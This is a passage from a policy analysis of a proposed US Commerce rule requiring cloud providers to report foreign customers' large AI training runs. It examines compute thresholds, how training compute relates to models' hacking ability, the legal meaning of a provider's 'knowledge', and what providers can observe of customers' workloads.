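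A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. It would also have had to give notice if it acquired a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS removed the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough connection could count as one cluster. It also raised the network speed threshold from 100 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower clusters.

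BIS specified that companies should measure a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which rules out the inflated figures in chip advertisements. It also specified that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. In this basic step of AI training, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Counting it as two operations is the industry's convention, used in Nvidia's published speeds and in the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. A company that counted it as one would have halved its total and could have brought a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations below the threshold. BIS did not specify the number of bits, however, so the same cluster could be above or below the speed threshold depending on whether its owner measured it with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

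Under the two sets of thresholds, an American developer that trained a model on 20,000 H100s for 146 days would have had to report it, because exceeding 10^26 operations was enough to require a report. If a Chinese developer had rented the same chips for the same period, the interim threshold would not have required the cloud company to report the run, at least if only the rented chips counted. The government would then have known more about domestic developers than about the foreign ones that had prompted the cloud rule.

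The September proposal did not remove this difference, because it was not the determination that section 4.2(c) required for foreign customers. If BIS had used the same approach in its interpretive rule on cloud customers, with 10^26 operations as a sufficient condition, the rule would have covered the 146-day run.

In its September proposal, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 American companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had required. This suggests that very few foreign customers would have qualified either, especially since they also had to meet the cluster condition.

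### A fixed number or an adjustable one

BSA wanted Commerce to define covered models by computing power, and suggested the order's figure of 10^26 operations. It argued that providers could apply an objective number more easily than they could judge whether a model has "technical parameters of concern", and that the number would focus the rule on the most capable models. BSA also objected that the draft let Commerce set technical conditions without a clear standard for measuring risk and then change them, leaving providers without predictable benchmarks.

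BSA admitted that the threshold would include customers who used a great deal of computing power for something other than training a powerful model, because providers often cannot tell the difference, and that it would miss small but powerful models. BSA was right that a measurable test is better than an undefined phrase, though how closely computing power corresponds to skill at cyberattacks is a separate problem.

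BSA, an industry group, was asking for a narrower rule, but its proposed test was in one respect broader than the White House's interim threshold and would have been harder to evade. Cloud providers would have reported when a foreign customer gained access to a large, defined amount of computing, with no minimum cluster size. Under that test, the customer with 20,000 H100s would have been covered once its use passed 10^26 operations.

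The case for leaving the number adjustable has since become stronger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) pointed out that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance tends to fall quickly as researchers improve their software and hardware. Two years later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If BIS had written 10^26 into the regulation, a foreign customer could by now have used American computers to train a model comparable to some of the world's best without any report.

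Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for rules on large AI developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quoted co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss capable models. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

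But there is also pressure to raise the threshold. As computing becomes cheaper, more developers can afford runs of any given size, and a threshold meant for a handful of models starts to include ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. In a similar analysis, Epoch AI concluded that regulators using such thresholds would have to either handle a large number of models or raise the thresholds over time. Commerce would have to decide whether it wanted to know about every model above a certain level of ability, which would mean lowering the threshold, or only about the most advanced ones, which might mean raising it. A formula that automatically adjusted the threshold each year would be a poor substitute for that judgement.

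Commerce could have addressed BSA's concern about predictability without fixing the number permanently. It could have published 10^26 in its first interpretive rule, given several months' notice of any change, and applied the new figure only to contracts signed afterwards. Providers would then have known the test for each deal when they made it. Putting the number in the regulation itself would have given them more certainty, but Commerce would ordinarily have needed another round of public comment to change it.

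Lowering the 10^26 figure alone would have achieved little, however. If Commerce had reduced it to 10^25 but still required a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the rule would have added only runs that used such a cluster for a few days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^25 operations in about three days. A customer with 20,000 H100s would pass the new figure in about 15 days but still not be covered, because its cluster would be too small. To cover that customer, Commerce would also have had to lower or drop the cluster requirement.

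## Whether training compute reveals a model's use in cyberattacks

Commerce wanted reports on models that could help with cyberattacks, but the interim threshold in Biden's order was based on training compute (the total number of operations in a training run) and the computing power of the cluster, not on hacking ability. The White House assumed that the models with the largest training runs were the most likely to be good at hacking. That assumption was reasonable in 2023 but is less so now, because developers have learned to get far more ability out of each operation.

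### The case for counting operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler made a detailed case for using training compute in regulation. They began with scaling laws, the regular relationships observed between the compute used in pre-training and a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Epoch AI likewise calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it do better on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Hacking ability probably increases with general ability to some extent, since a model that reads and writes code well already has much of the skill needed to find mistakes in code.

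The practical advantages of using compute matter more for a cloud rule. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model yet to test for hacking ability. A cloud company can check the figure without learning the customer's trade secrets. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold will generally end up with a worse model, which discourages evasion. A high threshold also spares small companies, since training cost is roughly proportional to compute.

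Heim and Koessler called training compute an imperfect proxy for how dangerous a model is. They recommended it as an initial filter that regulators could use to pick out models for closer study. Tests of those models would then help determine what precautions developers had to take.

Section 7.308 suits that role fairly well, because it would have required only a report. If the threshold had caught a harmless translation model, the provider would have filed an unnecessary report. Missing a dangerous model would have been a worse mistake, because Commerce would not have known whom to ask about it.

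According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" in 2024 and considered fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but had misjudged the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the laws that used them.

The reply is partly right, because a filter can miss the occasional small but dangerous model and still be useful. But it is not much use if most of the models worth knowing about fall below its compute threshold, and more of them do now than in 2024.

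### How quickly 10^26 became out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. It rises when researchers find better training methods, model designs or data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

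At that rate, reaching a given level of ability takes a sixth as much computing after one year and 1/216 as much after three. By December 2026, just over three years after Biden's order, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations when the White House chose that threshold would need about 5 × 10^23. Five hundred H100s could do that in 27 days at 40 per cent utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $650,000, compared with roughly $140 million for 10^26 operations.

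This result depends heavily on the sixfold figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. Three years at that rate would reduce the compute needed from 10^26 operations to only about 1.5 × 10^25.

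Patel and Han studied only pre-training, used at most 10^19 operations per run, and tested the models on relatively easy questions, so they could have missed gains that come from reinforcement learning or appear only in larger models. Neither study measured hacking. A foreign customer without the leading companies' unpublished methods might also progress more slowly than either study found.

Anthropic provided more direct evidence when it disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities.

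Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, however, which may include the models best at hacking. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26 operations, and used 3 × 10^26 as an illustrative figure for one of them. If Nesov is right, the threshold can still cover the strongest models when they are new. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, another developer could match a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations about seven months later, using only 10^26.

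### What tests of hacking ability show

Plotting models' hacking ability against their training compute would test the White House's assumption, but developers have not published enough figures for anyone to do this well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold dataset sizes and parameter counts, which outsiders need to estimate a model's training compute.

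The closest substitute is a chart in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plots models' scores against their release dates. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

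Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a flaw first, and Mythos Preview's advantage at that is less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic's programme offered participants up to $100 million in computing credits, so they may have found more because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned.

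Epoch also relayed a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. If so, models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can already do part of an attacker's work. But recognising a flaw that somebody else has found may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In these tests, a model starts with access to an imitation computer network and has to work through it to reach a goal. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview completed one test, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

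If Mythos Preview did have an unusually large training run, these results are some evidence that compute still matters for the hardest attacks. But better training methods could also explain them, and scores on another benchmark, CyScenarioBench, suggest that compute is not the only factor. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of the benchmark's tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Gemini 3 Pro was several months older than Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI lists both Google and Meta among the companies with enough hardware for large-scale training, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain their models' scores.

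### Abilities that training compute misses

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between training compute and hacking ability because it can add a lot of ability with relatively few operations. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This method suits hacking because a program can often check whether an attack worked. In CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, a model succeeds if its code crashes a program with a known flaw but does not crash the repaired version. A developer could use the same check to reward a model during training.

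Kaplan's article gave several examples of models with similar pre-training but different abilities. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss is not the same as compute, and the index does not specifically measure hacking, but a regulator who ranked these two models by pre-training loss would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above o3.

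Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually added only about 1 per cent to the number of operations. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

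Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since then. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It also found that the speedup roughly coincided with the greater use of reinforcement learning and the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A threshold based only on pre-training, the one kind of computing BIS mentioned in its draft, would leave out much of what has driven recent progress.

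Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other model's large training run without repeating it. Suppose a foreign company collects 500 billion tokens of answers about computer security and uses them to train a model with 30 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, the run takes 9 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The smaller model probably won't match the original in general, but it may come close in a narrow field.

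Fine-tuning a model whose weights are public takes even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says it typically takes under 1 per cent of the compute used in the original pre-training. For a model that took 10^25 operations, that is less than 10^23 operations, and 500 H100s can do 10^23 in about six days. A customer who wanted a hacking tool would have good reason to start with a public model, because its developer has already trained it in general knowledge of code and networks.

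A model's hacking ability also depends on how much computing the attacker uses to run it. The AI Security Institute let recent models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so an attempt of that length with a 500-billion-weight model needs about 10^20 operations. That is a millionth of the training threshold, or about 70 hours on a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. An attacker could afford hundreds of attempts, and none of that computing would count as training.

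But extra computing at the time of use does not make up for a weak model. In the same simulations, the older GPT-4o stopped improving long before it reached a limit of 10 million tokens. Training still limits what a model can do, but that limit depends on how the developer trained the model and what the model started from, as well as on the number of operations.

### How many models exceed 10^26

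No reliable public count exists of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, BIS thought that virtually no models in use had reached that level. Seven months later, Kumar and Manning published a median projection that 81 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year.

Large models are difficult to count because outsiders often have to infer their training compute. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores that matched or exceeded those of weaker models known to have used more than 10^25 operations. This was a sensible way to find candidates, but a high score becomes weaker evidence of a large training run as efficiency improves. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, as one would expect if outsiders had underestimated Anthropic's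 efficiency.

It is even harder to say how many foreign developers have trained models above 10^26 operations on American clouds. There were probably none in early 2024, when BIS published its draft. The most plausible candidate since then is ByteDance, the only foreign company among the seven that Epoch listed as having enough hardware for large-scale training. But the press reports on its rental from Oracle did not give a total number of operations. Reports under section 7.308 could have supplied this figure for American providers, although Commerce might have received hardly any reports with the interim threshold.

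### Other ways to decide what to report

Commerce could have kept a threshold based on the number of operations and lowered it over time, but it would have been hard to know how far. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the threshold after three years would be about 5 × 10^23 operations, while Patel and Han's figures imply one roughly thirty times higher. At the lower threshold, cloud providers would have to report a training run costing $650,000, which many ordinary companies could afford. The threshold would then no longer single out customers with exceptional resources, which was one of the main reasons for using compute.

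California has chosen to review its compute threshold regularly. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology must reassess each year which developers the law should cover. The legislature seems to have expected the threshold to become inadequate, since the law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models less advanced than those at the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. An annual review would have suited Commerce too, but only if officials had been willing to lower the threshold by a large factor when the evidence justified it.

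CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes other American bills that took their high thresholds from Biden's order, as well as some tests based on computing costs or a developer's revenue. Revenue would be a poor test for foreign cloud customers, since a front company for an intelligence service may have none. Computing cost would be a better test because the provider knows what it charges. But a fixed sum buys more operations each year as chips improve, so a cost threshold would gradually let larger training runs go unreported.

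Testing a model's hacking ability comes closest to measuring what Commerce wanted to know, but it is impractical as the first step because there is no model to test when the customer signs the contract. The provider may also never have access to the finished model. Tests during training can mislead. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic released in April was much better. Test scores also become outdated. Epoch found that models had come close to the maximum score on several of the benchmarks in its index, so a pass mark based on one of those would no longer distinguish a good hacking model from an excellent one.

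Heim and Koessler discussed another alternative, effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. A developer that used 10^25 operations with a method ten times as efficient as a standard one would have an effective compute of 10^26. Effective compute is a better guide to a model's ability than the raw number of operations, but a cloud company would need detailed knowledge of its customer's methods to calculate it.

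Hacking tests would have worked better as a second step. Section 7.308 would have let BIS ask for more information after a report, including the results of such tests once the model existed. BIS would still have needed something simpler to decide which customers to ask.

The most workable trigger for a cloud rule is probably the amount of computing a foreign customer rents, which is close to what BSA proposed. For example, Commerce could have required a report on anyone who rented more than 7 million H100-hours in a year. That is equivalent to 10,000 chips running for 29 days, enough for about 10^25 operations, and would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Commerce could have published conversion rates for newer hardware. One hour on a Rubin chip would count as about four H100-hours, based on the chips' 16-bit speeds. The provider could calculate the total from its own bills, without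 knowing the model's size or whether the customer was training a model.

As BSA admitted, such a rule would cover customers using the chips for other work. It would still miss a customer who fine-tunes a public model on 500 chips for a week. A large developer could also stay below the limit by splitting its rentals between several providers, unless Commerce required customers to disclose their other contracts. However, the rule would cover attackers who rent large numbers of chips to run finished models, and it would not go out of date each time a developer found a more efficient training method. BIS has since set its own capacity limit in the remote-access rule.

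Biden's order would not have allowed this approach, because it called only for reports on training, and renting computing capacity is not in itself training. A revived rule would probably need a new order, which could base reporting on rented capacity instead.

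## When a provider is taken to know

Under section 7.308, a provider would have had to report a covered transaction only if it had "knowledge" of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the word the meaning it has in the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting sensitive goods and technology. That meaning is broader than the everyday one, so a provider with a strong suspicion but no proof would often have counted as knowing.

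### The export-control definition

The definition, in section 772.1 of those regulations, covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists. A provider has this if, for example, its own engineers are helping the customer run the training. The definition also covers positive knowledge that something is "substantially certain to occur", which matters because many deals would become reportable before training began. A provider with a signed contract, a deposit and the customer's training schedule can be substantially certain that a planned run will take place, even though it cannot strictly know this.

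Knowledge also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur, though the definition gives no percentage. The provider itself must be aware of the probability, so it is not enough that an outsider would have judged it high. Officials can infer this awareness without an admission if the provider consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. For example, an account manager might read a customer's email about its very large new language model and ignore it, or see an attachment called "training plan" and delete it unopened.

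BIS has recently made more use of the full definition of knowledge. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), an article on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, describes a $140 million settlement and guilty plea by a seller of chip-design software over exports to China. BIS based its part of the case on what the company had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability, as well as what it actually knew.

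The high-probability test has been part of the export rules since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, and part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988. In bribery cases it applies mainly to payments made through agents. A company that pays a foreign consultant a suspiciously large commission cannot protect itself by never asking where the money goes. A cloud provider that avoids finding out what a large customer is doing is in a similar position.

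### "Knows or should know"

BIS described the offence differently in its introduction to the draft, where a provider would commit a violation by failing to report a deal it "knows or should know" about. In law, "should know" usually refers to what a reasonably careful person would have found out, so a company can fail that test through carelessness, without having suspected anything.

The definition lists "reason to know" as a variant of "know". Even if BIS had argued that "should know" was another variant, the provider would still have to be aware of a high probability, because a variant has the same meaning as the main term. Regulators can write a separate test if they want one. U.S. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), a definition from its rules on American investment abroad, lists "reason to know" as a third kind of knowledge, after actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. In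 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the export definition and replacing the words "high probability". Later sources still quote the old wording, so the change evidently did not take effect.

Some evidence supports a broader reading. Another Commerce definition, reproduced in eCFR's *Knowingly*, is almost identical but omits "reason to know", so a government lawyer could argue that those words must add something where they appear. The 2025 settlement also treated awareness of a high probability as one form of "reason to know", which suggests that BIS thinks there are other forms.

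On balance, "should know" sets a stricter test than the definition does. The definition ought to prevail because it is part of the proposed regulation, which the introduction only explains. The passage in the introduction also seems loosely written, since it refers to customers "obtaining or using" a covered model, although section 7.308 concerns only training. But a cautious provider would have prepared for the stricter test, and BIS could have removed the doubt by deleting three words.

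The phrase "could result" in the definition of a covered transaction is also a problem, because any provider that rents out an enormous cluster knows that the customer could train a covered model on it. Read literally, the knowledge requirement would exclude hardly any large rentals. BIS's example about computing credits supports a narrower reading, because it refers to what the foreign company "intends" to do with them, which would be unnecessary if the mere possibility of training were enough.

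### Whether a provider has to ask

Section 7.308 does not require providers to question their customers or monitor their machines. For other duties, providers would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" in checking the identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person, and make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that foreign resellers complied with the reporting rules. The provider's own duty to report has no similar wording, which suggests that BIS did not mean to require providers to investigate every foreign customer.

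Another part of the draft, however, suggested that providers were expected to look for foreign customers training covered models. In the form certifying its customer identification programme, each provider would have had to describe its procedures for identifying these customers and the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it used to detect such training. BIS did not require any particular tool, but a provider probably could not have left that part of the form blank. Commerce could also have audited the programme and recommended changes. Providers with an exemption for good security practice would not have had to file the form.

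The existing export rules cover when a company must ask about a customer. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "know your customer" guidance for exporters, bases the duty to inquire on red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that should make a company suspicious, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, the exporter can rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to check. If there is one, the exporter has to look into it and then reconsider the whole transaction. The sale can go ahead if the customer has a good explanation; otherwise the exporter should refuse the sale or take the matter to BIS. An exporter that proceeds without doing either risks being treated as having had "knowledge" of a violation.

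In its guidance, BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind". A company should not, for example, have its sales staff tell customers not to discuss how they plan to use a product. Such a policy would not protect the company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case. BIS adds that a company can be liable for what an employee knows, so it needs a way for sales staff to pass warnings to senior officials.

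This approach would have suited section 7.308 well. A provider that still had doubts after asking could have filed a report and carried on instead of turning down the business. But BIS's draft borrowed only the definition of knowledge, not the guidance, which is addressed to exporters. Providers would have had no firm assurance that they could rely on a customer's word when nothing looked suspicious.

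### The missing red flags

The draft has its own definition of a red flag, which is any behaviour suggesting that "malicious cyber-enabled activities" may be taking place. BIS used the term mainly in the section on exemptions. A provider seeking an exemption would have had to look out for signs such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and complaints from victims of identity theft. These signs may well help to catch a hacker, but they would rarely identify a large training run, which an established company can carry out under its own name while paying its bills on time.

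Under the draft's definition, a sign of training counts as a red flag only if it also indicates a possible cyberattack. Yet in the draft's introduction, BIS asked the public which red flags, if any, should "create a presumption" that a foreign person was training a model that met the technical conditions. BIS probably meant warning signs in general, as in the export guidance, but a final rule would have needed a second definition or a different term.

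BIS did not explain how the presumption would work either. Suppose it had adopted a red flag for any foreign customer that rented more than 50,000 advanced chips at once. It is unclear whether a provider could have rebutted the presumption with evidence that the customer was forecasting the weather, or would have had to report the customer regardless. Presuming that a customer is training a large AI model is also different from presuming that the provider knows about it. To be useful, the rule would have had to connect the two, for example by presuming that a provider that knew about the rental also knew about the training unless it had evidence to the contrary.

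### The May 2025 guidance

BIS never finalised the draft, so it never answered its own question about red flags. The closest it has come to an answer is a pair of documents about export controls, issued on 13 May 2025 under the Trump administration.

The first, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), warned that some dealings connected with AI training might need a licence. One was supplying advanced chips to a cloud company while knowing that it would use them to train models for businesses headquartered in China or certain other countries. Another was any service by a US person, including an American cloud provider, that the person knew might assist such training. The licence requirement applied only if the supplier or provider knew that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Oracle's reported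 rental to ByteDance would not have needed a licence on this ground unless Oracle knew that the models had such a use.

The second document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 red flags, including a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the export restrictions began, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is buying. The last red flag applies to a cloud company that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also advised chip sellers to get written statements from cloud companies that they were not providing chips to train models for businesses based in China or the other listed countries.

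The law firm Gibson Dunn, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025), thought the documents raised BIS's expectations of both cloud providers and the companies that supply them. But they would only partly have answered the 2024 question. Most of the red flags concern who the customer is and where the chips are going, which would help a provider discover that a customer was Chinese but not that it was training a very large model. The guidance does recommend extra scrutiny of data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips. Ten megawatts can power about 4,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which together reach roughly a sixth of the computing speed in the interim threshold's cluster condition when measured with 16-bit numbers.

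Around the same time, BIS adopted a presumption of sorts about the use of certain Chinese-made chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* called it the agency's first "high probability" presumption. It did not help providers decide whether a customer was training a covered model.

The May 2025 guidance probably still stands. There is no sign that BIS has withdrawn it, and it relies on general controls on military and weapons uses that do not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for chips. BIS announced that same month that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally rescinded the rule in its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), whose summary does not mention withdrawing the guidance. BIS has also kept the related licence requirement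 for selling advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June. The guidance is less important now, however, because the remote-access rule requires licences for large-scale access by Chinese companies even if nobody suspects a military use.

In January 2025 BIS added a red flag to its "know your customer" list for providers that helped train certain advanced models for companies based outside a group of approved countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. This was much closer to section 7.308 than anything in the May guidance, but it applied only to models whose weights fell under export classification 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule abolished that classification, so the red flag no longer applies to any models.

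### Three customers

Three invented customers illustrate how the standard would have worked. In each case, the provider has confirmed that the customer is a foreign company, and the interim threshold is in force. The customers use Rubin chips at 40 per cent utilisation, with performance measured at 16-bit precision.

The first customer, a company in Seoul, tells a sales engineer that it will train a model with 600 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens, using 40,000 chips in one data centre. At six operations per weight per token, the run will take 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the cluster is large enough to meet the other condition. Once the contract is signed, the provider can be substantially certain that a covered run will take place and has to report it. If the sales engineer tells nobody, the provider may still be liable, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer.

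Suppose instead that the company says its model will have 70 billion weights and train on 15 trillion tokens. That would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold, and the provider could normally take the customer's word for it. But 40,000 Rubin chips could do that in a little over a day. If the customer has reserved them for two months, the order is far larger than the stated model needs, and the provider should ask what the rest of the time is for.

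The second customer reserves 100,000 chips for two months and says nothing about its plans. The cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about a week, so the provider knows that a covered run is possible. Whether one is highly probable depends on the customer. A company known for developing large language models is very likely to be training one, especially if it wants all the chips on one fast network for a fixed period. A company with a popular chatbot might need the chips to answer its users' questions, although it would be strange for that need to end after two months. A national weather service might be running simulations.

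The reservation alone probably does not amount to knowledge, but it is a reason to ask. If the customer gives a believable answer, the provider can rely on it unless other facts contradict it. If the customer refuses to answer, the provider would be wise to file a report. The worst choice would be to avoid asking for fear of the answer, because that is wilful avoidance.

The third customer is the hardest case. It rents 5,000 chips from each of six sales teams at the same provider. Each team thinks it has a medium-sized client, and no single team's rental would meet the cluster condition. But the chips are all in one data centre, and the customer connects them into a single cluster of 30,000, which meets the condition and can reach 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

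Each employee knows only part of this. Export Law Blog, discussing a BIS case against Amplifier Research, complained that the export definition does not explain when a company, rather than its employees, knows something. BIS's guidance allows it to attribute one employee's knowledge to the company, but here no employee knows all of it. The case that the provider knew is stronger if someone in billing can see all six rentals on one account. It is weaker if the customer used six subsidiaries with different names, though the ownership checks elsewhere in the draft might have linked them.

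An honest provider that had never noticed the connection between a customer's rentals would probably not have had "knowledge" under the definition. It might well have failed the "should know" test, though, since a careful company would add up what it rents to each customer. A provider that kept its teams from sharing records so that nobody could add up the rentals would have deliberately avoided learning the total, and it would have failed both tests.

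### Hindsight and deliberate ignorance

Companies have reason to worry about a standard that lets officials infer what they knew. If a foreign customer's model is later used in a serious attack, investigators will read the provider's emails and invoices already knowing about the attack. A large order, a vague answer and an unusual request for faster network links may then look like warnings, even though hundreds of innocent customers did the same. The law firm Arnold & Porter raised a related concern about the May 2025 guidance, in which BIS warned that it might put foreign companies on its trade blacklist for training certain models even if they had not broken the export rules. According to the firm's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), this threatened to punish companies that lacked the required knowledge.

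Requiring proof of actual knowledge would largely remove this risk, but it would also reward providers for not asking questions. If two providers each received the second customer's order for 100,000 chips, one that asked what the chips were for would learn about the training run and have to report it, while one that didn't ask would have no duty to report. Customers who wanted to avoid a report would soon learn which provider to use, and the more careful provider would lose business. The high-probability test exists to prevent this, and BIS was right to use it.

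The worry about hindsight is a better argument against "should know", under which a provider could be liable for an honest failure to notice something. BIS did expect unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties more often than criminal ones, but a company that had made a reasonable effort still could not have been sure it had done enough.

BIS could have solved most of this by settling the question it had asked about presumptions. It could have required providers to ask about a foreign customer's plans whenever the chips that customer rented across all its accounts could together exceed the threshold during the rental period. A provider that asked, got a plausible written answer and had no evidence against it would then have been safe even if the customer had lied. The second customer would have had to explain its plans, and the provider would have had to add up the third customer's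 rentals. The work would have been modest, because very few customers rent computing on this scale.

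## What a provider can see of a customer's training run

A provider can know about a training run, or deliberately ignore one, only if it has some sign of it. Providers can see a lot about the hardware a customer uses, but much less about what the customer does with it.

### Bills, networks and power

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers collect, based on published privacy policies and six interviews with cloud companies. Every provider has billing records showing the type and number of chips a customer rented and for how many hours. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the provider creates them. The contract may also state the length of the reservation and the speed of the network links the customer asked for.

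The provider knows its own network layout, and therefore which machines could work together on one job. It meters the data entering and leaving the data centre. To catch faults, it monitors power draw and the traffic between machines. Some providers also record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are.

Providers do not normally collect the customer's code, training data or run settings. Without these, a provider cannot tell how many weights the model has, how many tokens it is trained on or how good it is at finding software flaws. Indirect clues are ambiguous. A saved copy of a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. The provider might notice a terabyte arriving in storage, but a terabyte of encrypted seismic data would look much the same.

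In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), eleven trade associations told Commerce that providers did not "readily have access" to information about customers' AI training practices. BSA went further, claiming that providers cannot tell what large amounts of computing are used for.

BSA's claim is too strong. The companies that Heim and colleagues interviewed said that providers often already used readings from their machines to understand customers' work and improve their services. That doesn't mean providers routinely work out everything they could. *Workload Intelligence* (2025) describes customers' work as "largely opaque" to cloud platforms, which typically learn little more than the type of virtual machine. *Towards Cloud Efficiency with Large-scale Workload Characterization* (2024) surveyed the owners of 188 of Microsoft's internal workloads because the information needed was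 often not readily available. The survey covered matters such as tolerance for delay, not AI training, but Microsoft evidently could not get all the information it wanted from its own machines.

### Encryption and bare metal

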